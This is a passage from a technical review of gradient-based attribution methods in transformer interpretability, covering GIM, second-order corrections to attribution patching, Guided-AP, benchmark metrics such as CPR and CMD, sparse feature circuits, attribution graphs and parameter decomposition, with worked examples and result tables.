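To see whether this happens in real models, Edin and colleagues took the most important 1% of attention weights and selected cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and all such positions had similar slopes. Each input had between 65 and 1,200 of these cases on average, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together generally had a bigger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Since they selected cases that fit the theory, this shows that attention self-repair occurs, but not how much of a typical head's behaviour it affects.

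### The three changes in GIM

Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass in three ways and leaves the forward pass alone.

The first change flattens the attention weights by dividing all matching scores by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. GIM uses a temperature of 2 when it computes the softmax's slope, so positions that had almost no weight now count. For example, scores of 5, 5 and 0 give weights close to those in the earlier example. The slope for the first score is 0.0017 with the ordinary weights and 0.019 with the flattened ones. The table compares the resulting estimates with the actual change in the head's output when a score falls from 5 to 0.

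| Scores lowered from 5 to 0 | Exact change | Estimate from the ordinary slope | Estimate with a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first only | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.095 |
| The first and second | −0.330 | −0.017 | −0.189 |

The higher temperature gives a much better estimate of the joint effect, but its estimate for a single score is almost 30 times too large.

The second change holds the normalisation factor constant, as RelP does. Edin and colleagues do this for a different reason, to exclude the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to normalisation.

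The third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an input of 3 produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, so the matching score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the score by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by the input change of 3 gives 360, twice the true value. Halving the gradient to 60 gives the correct value of 180.

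As with the GELU rule, the correction is exact only for a change to zero. If the input falls from 3 to 2, the score falls from 180 to 80. The ordinary gradient estimates this change of −100 as −120, while the halved gradient gives −60, which is further off. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other. If a patch sets only the query to zero, the ordinary gradient correctly gives 180 and the halved gradient gives 90.

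GIM therefore overlaps with RelP, at least in the form that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested on IOI:

| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Constant factor | Constant factor |
| Activation function | Constant multiplier | Ordinary slope |
| Attention softmax | Ordinary slope | Slope at a temperature of 2 |
| Gates in MLP layers | Halved | Halved |
| Query–key and weight–value products | Ordinary slope | Halved |

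### Which change is responsible for GIM's results

Edin and colleagues used GIM's backward pass in edge attribution patching (EAP) and tested the combination on MIB. It averaged 2.13 on CPR, a score that is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.93 for plain EAP. It scored higher than EAP-IG-inputs in all 11 combinations of model and task, with about the same compute as plain EAP. On CMD, which measures distance from the full model's behaviour, GIM and EAP-IG-inputs both averaged 0.07. GIM was better in three cases, worse in four and tied in the other four.

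GIM's circuits scored higher than circuits built from the exact effects of edges in two of the three cases where both were available. In Qwen, GIM's CPR was 2.02 against 1.21 on IOI, and 2.47 against 0.85 on multiple choice. We would expect this if joint effects matter when thousands of edges are ablated together, although Mueller and colleagues computed the exact effects on fewer examples.

These results don't show that attention self-repair was the reason. Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately only on a different task, scoring a prompt's tokens by their importance to the answer. They chose this task because it takes less compute and uses the same gradients. They measured comprehensiveness, which is how far the output falls as the highest-scoring tokens are replaced, and sufficiency, which is how far it falls as the lowest-scoring ones are replaced. The table averages their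 results over 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The higher temperature, which GIM introduced to address attention self-repair, made little difference. Most of the benefit came from constant normalisation and halving, which earlier LRP methods also used. Adding any single change to the ordinary gradient gave small and inconsistent gains. As an exception to the average results, removing constant normalisation improved comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

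The temperature could matter more for circuits, which depend on edges into queries and keys, but Edin and colleagues didn't test this. Until someone does, GIM's high CPR is better evidence for the whole combination than for the self-repair explanation.

### What CPR and CMD reward

Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM does better on CPR because it is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. MIB ignores the sign of an edge's score when selecting edges for CMD, so getting the sign right helps only with CPR. They also consider CMD flawed, because a method that correctly finds strong harmful edges will include them in its circuits, which lowers the circuits' performance.

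A small example supports this objection. Suppose a model has four edges that contribute +2, −1.9, +1 and +0.9 to the logit difference, for a total of 2, and the contributions simply add up. A method that scores all four perfectly would produce circuits with these levels of faithfulness:

| Edges in the circuit | Chosen by signed score (CPR) | Chosen by absolute score (CMD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
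| 2 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This method's scores are perfect, but the drop to 0.05 still worsens its CMD. CPR has the opposite problem, because the two circuits that overshoot the model's behaviour raise it. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so most of GIM's gain from 1.56 to 2.13 probably comes from overshooting too.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that overshooting at some circuit sizes can also hide poor performance at others. Their own method learns a ranking of components by training for a large logit difference, and its average CPR on the MIB leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested the circuits that Arora and colleagues released on 12 combinations of model and task, and found that the high CPR came mostly from overshooting.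 The circuits had an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with about 0.24 for a competing method with a lower CPR. For someone who wants to know how the model produces its actual output, a CPR of 2 is no better than a CPR of 1 and may be worse.

### Single effects and joint effects

Zhang and Wang compared how well GIM and plain AtP estimate the exact effects of single attention heads. Their main measure was the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. GIM was significantly worse than AtP on 12 of 13 tasks. The table shows four of these tasks, along with the share of those five heads that each method also ranked in its top five.

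| Task and model | Error: AtP | Error: GIM | Top heads found: AtP | Top heads found: GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 54.7% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 19.8% | 30.6% | 77.6% | 67.6% |
| Facts, Gemma-2 2B | 51.7% | 77.7% | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 | 44.1% | 41.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |

GIM had the smaller error only on the greater-than task in GPT-2, and even there it found fewer of the top heads. The worse rankings show that scale wasn't the only problem, since halving gradients could have made all the scores too small without changing their order.

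This doesn't contradict the MIB results, because the two tests have different right answers. Redundant attention scores are like the two heads of the OR gate in the first section, so giving both high attribution is an error on Zhang and Wang's measure but helps on MIB. In the earlier example with scores of 5, 5 and 0, the higher temperature made the single-score estimate much worse and the joint estimate much better. Zhang and Wang say their results don't invalidate GIM for its intended use.

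Conversely, accurate estimates of single effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* notes. Zhang and Wang's correction, which is meant to estimate single effects, had a CPR no higher than GIM's in any of the six MIB cases they tested. On multiple choice in Qwen, its CPR was 1.33 and GIM's was 2.47. But its CMD there was 0.03, compared with GIM's 0.10, so its circuits behaved more like the model.

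GIM assumes that a change to an earlier component always affects all the redundant attention scores together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, because a patch may change only one of the scores, and then the single effect is the right one to estimate. GIM is therefore a risky way to choose components for activation patching, which measures their single effects. It makes more sense for building circuits, where the experimenter ablates many edges together.

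In a smaller test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That figure seems to describe the typical head rather than the five most important ones, so GIM may improve most estimates while distorting the largest. Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM only as a change to the softmax's backward pass, so it is unclear whether it included constant normalisation and halving. RelP also holds the normalisation factor constant, and its estimates correlated well with exact effects in most models, so the higher temperature and the halving inside attention are more likely causes of GIM's errors. Zhang and Wang left both RelP and AtP\* out of their main comparison.

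## Measuring and correcting the error of attribution patching, 2026

RelP and GIM replace slopes that are often misleading, but neither method shows how wrong a particular estimate is. Two methods from 2026 are designed to measure that error. Zhang and Wang calculate part of it from how the gradient changes, then use the result to correct estimates and flag unreliable ones. Guided-AP, which followed in October, measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the other estimates.

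### Adding the second-order term

Attribution patching (AtP) keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and Zhang and Wang keep one more. If δ is the change in a component's activation, a′ − a, then

exact effect = δ · ∇f(a) + ½ δ · Hδ + remainder

The first term is AtP's estimate. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how each entry of the gradient changes with each entry of the activation. If a component's activation is a single number, H is the ordinary second derivative.

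In the earlier sigmoid example, where a patch lowers an attention score from 6 to −2, AtP estimates a change of −0.02, while the true change is −0.88. The second derivative at 6 is about −0.0025, so the second-order term adds ½ × 64 × (−0.0025) = −0.08. The corrected estimate is −0.10, still only about a ninth of the true change. The curve is so flat at 6 that its curvature there predicts little of the drop further on.

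For an activation of 768 numbers, the Hessian has 589,824 entries. But the formula only needs the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which measures how the gradient changes as the activation moves in the direction δ. Pearlmutter's *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (1994) gives a way to compute this product exactly without building the matrix, using about as much computation as a gradient. With modern software, it takes two steps:

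1. Compute the gradient and take its dot product with δ, which gives a single number.
2. Compute the gradient of that number while holding δ fixed. The result is Hδ.

Suppose the metric is x²y and a patch moves the activation (x, y) from (1, 2) to (2, 3), so δ is (1, 1). The gradient is (2xy, x²), or (4, 1) at the starting point, so AtP's estimate is 4 + 1 = 5. The dot product in step 1 is 2xy + x². Its gradient is (2x + 2y, 2x), so Hδ is (6, 2) at the starting point. The correction is ½ × (6 + 2) = 4, so the new estimate is 9. The exact effect is 12 − 2 = 10.

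In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, computing a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as computing a gradient in JAX, and four to five times as long for two transformers in PyTorch. Zhang and Wang's correction took about 2.8 times as long as plain AtP on Pythia-410M.

### Taking several short steps

A second-order estimate is more accurate over short distances, so Zhang and Wang also divide the path from a to a′ into K equal steps. At each step, they recompute the gradient and the Hessian-vector product, estimate the change over that step, and add up the results. Four steps in the sigmoid example give a total close to the truth:

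| Step | 6 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 2 to 0 | 0 to −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated change | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.37 | −0.50 | −0.95 |
| True change | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.88 |

If the Hessian changes smoothly along the path, the remainder after one step is at most proportional to the cube of the distance. Splitting the path into K equal steps reduces this limit to 1/K³ of its size for each step and 1/K² for all the steps together. Calculating the limit requires knowing how quickly the Hessian can change. Zhang and Wang estimated this rate from three points on each path, which can miss the fastest change. Their limit is therefore useful but not guaranteed. It held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2 2B.

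Applying the second-order correction in a single large step can make a good estimate much worse. For a patch in the opposite direction, from −2 to 6, AtP's estimate of 0.84 is close to the true change of 0.88. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 3.40, because the curve bends upwards at −2 and the term extends this bend well past the point where the curve levels off. Applying the correction in four smaller steps gives 0.92.

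### Tests on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang compared their estimates with activation patching on seven models from five families. They swapped the names in the IOI prompts and replaced one token with a random token in the greater-than and factual recall prompts. The table shows the error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as in the previous section's comparison with GIM. Their version of integrated gradients (IG) changes one head at a time, so, unlike EAP-IG, it estimates the same effect as activation patching.

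| Model and task | AtP | One step | Five steps | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

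One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was IOI in Pythia-410M, where it more than doubled the error, as in the overshooting example. Five steps reversed that increase and greatly reduced the error on IOI in most models, but they reduced it much less on factual recall.

The remaining error on factual recall is hard to explain by curvature. If the metric changes smoothly, both the multi-step correction and this version of IG should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but their errors stayed near 41% in Gemma-2 2B. On IOI in Pythia-410M, IG's error was 18.5% with 35 steps, slightly higher than with ten. Something else probably contributes, such as numerical error or a mismatch between the intervention and the path used to compute gradients.

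Zhang and Wang also report that one step reduced the error for the typical attention head by 72% to 90%. In Gemma-2 2B, the median error fell from 7.4% to 0.8%. The error on the five most important heads for factual recall only fell from 51.7% to 43.2%, and these are the heads that matter most to someone looking for the ones behind a behaviour.

For neurons, the benefit depends on where the patch is made. In Pythia-410M, one step reduced the median error from 35.2% to 11.7% when the patch changed the input to a neuron's activation function, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% when it changed the output. Both patches have the same exact effect, since the corrupted input produces the corrupted output, and both act through the same later layers. Most of AtP's error for these neurons must therefore come from the activation function. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's claim that the later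 network causes most of the error. It also supports Kramár and colleagues' decision to score neurons after the activation function, which removes most of the error without a second-order correction.

The comparison with AtP\* is weak. AtP\* is missing from the main table and appears only in the 20-prompt test on Pythia-410M, where it reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%. One second-order step reduced the same error to 1.0%. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, but the softmax correction in AtP\* is for queries and keys. They also wrote their own version of AtP\*, and describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region" changes. The original GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time. The test therefore doesn't show how well second-order correction compares with AtP\* on the failures that AtP\* was designed to fix.

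### A head that AtP ranked too low

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small belongs to the hand-identified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Across 50 prompts, its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching (AtP) estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th.

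A researcher who measured heads in order of their corrected estimates would reach L4H11 after 12 runs instead of 27, but a search that stopped at the top ten would still miss this head. The corrected top ten contained nine of the ten heads with the largest exact effects, compared with eight for AtP. Activation patching could easily measure all 144 heads, so the example is more useful for showing the kind of error than for showing a saving in runs.

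### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction to judge whether AtP's estimate is trustworthy:

reliability score = |½ δ · Hδ| / |AtP's estimate|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. For L4H11, the correction was 0.404 − 0.174 = 0.230, so the score was 0.230 / 0.174 = 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3.

They tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, so a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of all estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, so a flagged estimate was roughly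 twice as likely to be bad as one chosen at random.

The score did much better when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects, with an AUC above 0.97. Many of its mistakes therefore concern components that hardly matter. But it can also fail on large effects, because it measures curvature only at the starting point. Three patches in the sigmoid example show the possible outcomes:

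| Patch | Exact change | AtP | Reliability score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 | 4.0 | Correctly flagged |
| −2 to 6 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 3.0 | False alarm |
| 0 to 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | Missed error |

The sigmoid has no curvature at 0, so the score for the last patch is 0 even though AtP's estimate is three times too large.

Zhang and Wang suggest screening components with AtP and correcting only those with high scores. On IOI in GPT-2, they report 91% of the full correction's benefit for 26% of its computation. However, the numerator of the score is the correction itself, so computing the score exactly for every component already produces every correction, and applying only some of them saves no computation. The workflow makes more sense if high-scoring components go on to a slower check, such as activation patching.

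### Whether the correction costs less than the exact answer

A Hessian-vector product takes roughly as much computation as four forward passes, so computing one for each component would take longer than activation patching. Second-order correction can save compute only if one product can be used for many components.

An appendix to Zhang and Wang's paper describes such a shared product. It moves all components at once and splits the result among them, so each component's share includes its interactions with the others. Suppose the metric is a × b, and both a and b go from 1 to 0. Patching a alone changes the metric by −1, which AtP estimates correctly. The shared product also accounts for the fall in b, which adds 0.5 to the estimate for a and brings it to −0.5.

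The paper's compute tables instead count passes for each head separately. By that count, five second-order steps take ten passes per head, the same as ten steps of IG. Yet Zhang and Wang ran the five-step method on Llama-3.1 8B and judged IG infeasible on that model, at about 25 GPU-days per task. Sharing one product across heads could explain the difference, but it wouldn't estimate the heads' isolated effects.

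*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, which proposes Guided-AP, reports that correcting 256 neurons in Gemma-2 9B took about 19 seconds with one step per neuron and 169 seconds with five. Measuring the exact effects of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

Flipping the sign of each component's change at random and averaging over several products reduces the interactions in a shared product. The interaction terms cancel on average, but they add a lot of noise. For IOI in Qwen3-8B, the typical noise from one product was 5.8 times the quantity of interest with 32 heads, and 77 times with all 1,152. Noise falls with the square root of the number of products, so with all the heads it would take about 77² ≈ 5,900 products to reduce the noise to the size of that quantity, while exact patching would need only 1,152 runs.

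### Guided-AP on a single prompt

Zhang, Zheng and Wang start from two patterns in AtP's errors. Many components' errors have the same sign on a given prompt, and a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task. A few exact measurements can therefore help correct the other estimates.

For a single prompt pair, Guided-AP works on one layer's neurons at a time:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with AtP.
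2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and choose 64 neurons at random, eight from each group.
3. Measure these 64 exactly and take the median of AtP's errors.
4. Measure the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

If five sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.50, the median, −0.02, is close to most of them, while the mean, 0.084, would shift the other estimates in the wrong direction. The sample must also include ordinary neurons. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang instead took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

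Guided-AP had less error than spending the same time exactly measuring the effects with the largest estimates. Its error was 17% lower on IOI in Gemma-2 9B, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. On Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, its error was 11% to 24% lower. The next table shows the total error as a percentage of the total size of all effects, and the time per layer, for a smaller set of 30 prompts per task on Gemma-2 9B.

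| Method | IOI error | Time | Facts error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 1.47% | 0.3 s | 1.83% | 0.3 s |
| AtP, then exact checks | 1.29% | 2.6 s | 1.73% | 1.3 s |
| AtP\*, then exact checks | 1.29% | 3.5 s | 1.72% | 2.7 s |
| One second-order step, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 s | 1.76% | 18.7 s |
| Five second-order steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 s | 1.76% | 169.2 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 s | 1.23% | 1.3 s |
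| Activation patching for all neurons | 0% | 125.2 s | 0% | 53.4 s |

AtP was already accurate here, so the relative reductions amount to about half a percentage point or less. Part of the shared error may have been rounding error in the measurements. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang recalculated Gemma-2 9B's final outputs at higher numerical precision, the reductions for that model fell to between 10% and 23%.

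Guided-AP makes the estimated sizes of effects more accurate, but it does little to find an important neuron that AtP ranked too low, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order. This limitation hardly mattered in these tests, because both Guided-AP and the plain checks found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

The saving in time depends on the accuracy required. Bringing the average error on IOI below 1% by checking the largest estimates took 2,416 measurements per layer and 16.4 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 checks were enough and took 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3 seconds.

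### Guided-AP across many prompts

Guided-AP estimates each component's average effect over many prompts. It first measures the effects of some components exactly on a set of calibration prompts, then adds each measured component's average error to its average AtP estimate on new prompts, with no further measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang made 1,600 measurements over 50 calibration prompts for each combination of model and task, and tested the corrections on 100 other prompts. On factual recall, the corrections reduced the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads.

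The same procedure increased the error on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, and didn't clearly reduce it on subject-verb agreement in either model. One likely cause is that it used the size of AtP's estimate to choose which heads to measure on each prompt. Suppose a head's error is −0.1 on nine prompts and 0.5 on a tenth, where the estimate is also unusually large. The average error is −0.04, but if the procedure measures the head only on the tenth prompt, it corrects for an error of 0.5 and makes the estimate far worse. Researchers could reduce this risk by choosing calibration measurements at random and testing the correction on a few more prompts.

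Calibration data can also help choose which heads to measure exactly on each new prompt. This requires predicting only the size of each error, not its sign. With 16 measurements per prompt and the calibration time included, Guided-AP had 12% less error on IOI than measuring the heads with the largest estimates in Qwen3-8B, but 29% more in Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang project that using calibration to correct averages becomes worthwhile after about 500 to 2,700 prompts in the cases where it helps, and that using it to choose measurements can take up to 24,000 prompts to do so. For an analysis of 100 prompts, directly checking the largest estimates was better than calibration in every case.

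### Accurate single effects and circuits

Zhang, Zheng and Wang's warning that accurate single effects don't make a circuit faithful applies even if every effect is exact, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove. The effect of patching A and B together is

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B

Larger sets have an interaction term for every pair, every group of three, and so on. Measurements of single components contain none of these terms. In the OR gate from the first section, both single effects are zero, so the interaction accounts for the whole joint effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

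More accurate edge scores can still help in practice. In five of six combinations of model and task from MIB, Zhang and Wang's five-step circuits had a lower CMD than circuits from either EAP or EAP-IG-inputs, so they behaved more like the full model. Most of the differences were small. Zhang and Wang corrected each edge separately for this test, which would take a lot of compute when searching for circuits in a large model.

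### Choosing a correction

No published comparison tests all of these methods on the same components and prompts, so the choices below combine results from different experiments.

| Purpose | Reasonable choice | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring whole layers, or heads in a small model | Activation patching | One run per component and prompt pair |
| Finding important heads or neurons over many prompts | AtP with the softmax correction for queries and keys, then exact checks | A few passes per prompt pair, plus the checks |
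| Looking for missed components on one prompt pair | AtP\*, then exact checks | Up to one extra backward pass per layer, plus the checks |
| Estimating the size of every neuron's effect on one prompt pair | Guided-AP | 256 exact measurements per layer in the tests |
| Estimating average effects over thousands of prompts | Guided-AP, after testing the correction on separate prompts | 1,600 calibration measurements in the tests |
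| Building a circuit that behaves like the full model | EAP or EAP-IG | One backward pass, or about five |
| Building a circuit that performs the task strongly | EAP with GIM | One backward pass |

Zhang and Wang recommend one second-order step for models with at least 8 billion parameters, and five steps or IG for smaller models. The later timings make this hard to justify when only a few estimates look suspicious, because activation patching is then faster and gives the exact answer.

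## Attribution to learned features, neurons and weights, 2024–2026

The corrections in the previous section make scores for heads and neurons more accurate, but a head or neuron may be the wrong thing to score. If a neuron takes part in several unrelated computations, a high score shows that it matters on the chosen prompts but not what it does there. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a polysemantic neuron has large activations for two distinct concepts, and intervening on those activations changes behaviour related to both. Many early studies checked only what made a neuron activate, which is partly why researchers reopened the question in 2026.

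The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each one a direction spread over many neurons. To find these directions, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the activation by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero number. These directions are called features. A transcoder has the same structure, but it reads an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer's computation.

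### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied attribution patching to SAE features. They wrote each activation as

activation = sum of (feature's value × feature's direction) + constant + error

where the error is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. For example, if the activation is (3, 1, 0.2) and the features rebuild (3, 1, 0), the error is (0, 0, 0.2). Since the two sides are always equal, an experimenter can treat the features and the error as components of the model without changing its output. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. The errors held between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

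They then estimated the exact effect of every feature and error node, and kept those above a threshold. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most of these but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. They scored the edges with a similar calculation.

Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. The test started at layer 2 because earlier features mostly respond to particular words, and the test prompts contained different words. They also tested completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. Removing a few nodes eliminated the model's performance, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect.

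Some of this success came from the error nodes, which contain activity that nobody had interpreted. Each error node is a whole vector but counts as a single node, so a circuit of 100 nodes can contain far more information than 100 neurons. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance fell sharply and could no longer reach its previous maximum. Removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than neurons, but the 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

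They also used the features to change a classifier they had trained to predict a person's profession from a biography. In the training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those related to gender. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after some retraining. Ablating neurons instead gave 75.5%. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this dataset is too simple to validate the technique, though it doesn't conclude that the technique is bad. As the title indicates, the technique could succeed here by removing features for individual tokens, which would be much less useful where the unwanted signal is harder to spot.

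### Attribution graphs

Gradient scores for SAE features still have to pass through the model's own MLP layers, which are nonlinear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They then built a graph for one prompt at a time:

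1. Replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder's features. This is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run.
3. At every layer and token position, add an error node equal to the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's version.
4. Compute the edges between active features, and prune those with little influence on the output.

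After step 2, each feature affects the next only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Suppose a feature has a value of 2, an attention head passes on half of what the feature writes, and each unit that arrives adds 1.5 to a later feature's input. The edge between the two features is then 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. The edges into a feature, including those from error nodes, add up to its total input apart from a constant. Because these steps are linear, a gradient gives the edge values exactly, without the saturation errors that occur in attribution patching.

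Limiting the graph to one prompt also helps avoid strong connections in the weights that hardly ever matter because the features they link are rarely active together. Researchers at Anthropic call these connections interference weights, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. However, each graph explains only one answer, and many graphs don't easily combine into a general account of the model.

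The edges are exact only for the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues also had to show that the original model works in a similar way. Without error nodes, the replacement model built from their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the error nodes in step 3 makes the two models agree perfectly on the chosen prompt, but it would do so even if the features had captured nothing.

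A more demanding test is to change features in the original model. The experimenter picks a group of features from the graph, adds their output vectors to the original model's activations or subtracts them, and checks whether later features and the model's answer change as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a well-known example. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

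When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model on larger sets of prompts, features with more influence in the graph also tended to have larger effects. The agreement was only partial, and it was weaker in layers further from the intervention, as errors built up from layer to layer. The successful examples are also a selected group, since Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

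### Attributing attention scores

Ameisen and colleagues listed several gaps in their method. Error nodes are unexplained, the graph omits inactive features that could have mattered, and one concept may be split over many features. They considered the failure to explain attention especially serious. The graph takes attention weights as given, so it can show that a head carried information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the source word.

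For some behaviours, the main thing to explain is why attention heads attend where they do. On the IOI task, a graph with fixed attention weights would give the S-inhibition heads no credit for changing where the name movers attend, and neither would RelP's attention rule. Multiple-choice questions are similar, since the model has to attend to the right option before it can copy its letter.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs to attention in July 2025, in a paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The query and the key behind a head's matching score each depend linearly on the residual stream at their own positions once the normalisation factors are fixed. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

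score = sum over features i at the query position and j at the key position of (value of i) × (value of j) × (strength with which the head matches i to j)

Suppose the query position has two active features, with values 2 and 1, and the key position has one, with value 3. If the head matches the first query feature to the key feature with strength 0.5 and the second with strength −0.2, the two pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 and 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6, and the score is 2.4. Researchers can then see which pair made the head attend to the word at the key position.

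With 50 active features at each position, a single attention score has 2,500 terms, one for each pair of features, and every head has a score for every pair of positions. These terms account for the score before the softmax, but the attention weight also depends on all the other scores. A position can lose most of its attention weight because another position's score rose, even if its own score is unchanged.

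### Decomposing the weights

SAEs and transcoders look for structure in a model's activations, but its weights can also be decomposed. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into a sum of components, each with as many parameters as the whole network. APD looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

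APD uses gradients to choose which components an input needs. It multiplies each component's weights by the gradient of the network's output with respect to those weights, which estimates how much the output would change if the component were removed. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates, runs the network with only those, and trains the components to reduce the difference from the original output. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* tested this on three toy models, including one designed to show superposition and one whose mechanisms spread over several layers. Its proposed next steps include reducing the computation required, making the method less sensitive to its settings, and improving the attributions.

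Bad attributions do more harm in APD than in a circuit search. A false negative in a circuit search leaves one component out of a list, but APD uses attributions throughout training, so a component that wrongly gets a low score on an input isn't trained to perform its function on that input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dropped gradient attributions from the successor method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, because the attributions were often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. The researchers also wanted to avoid choosing k in advance.

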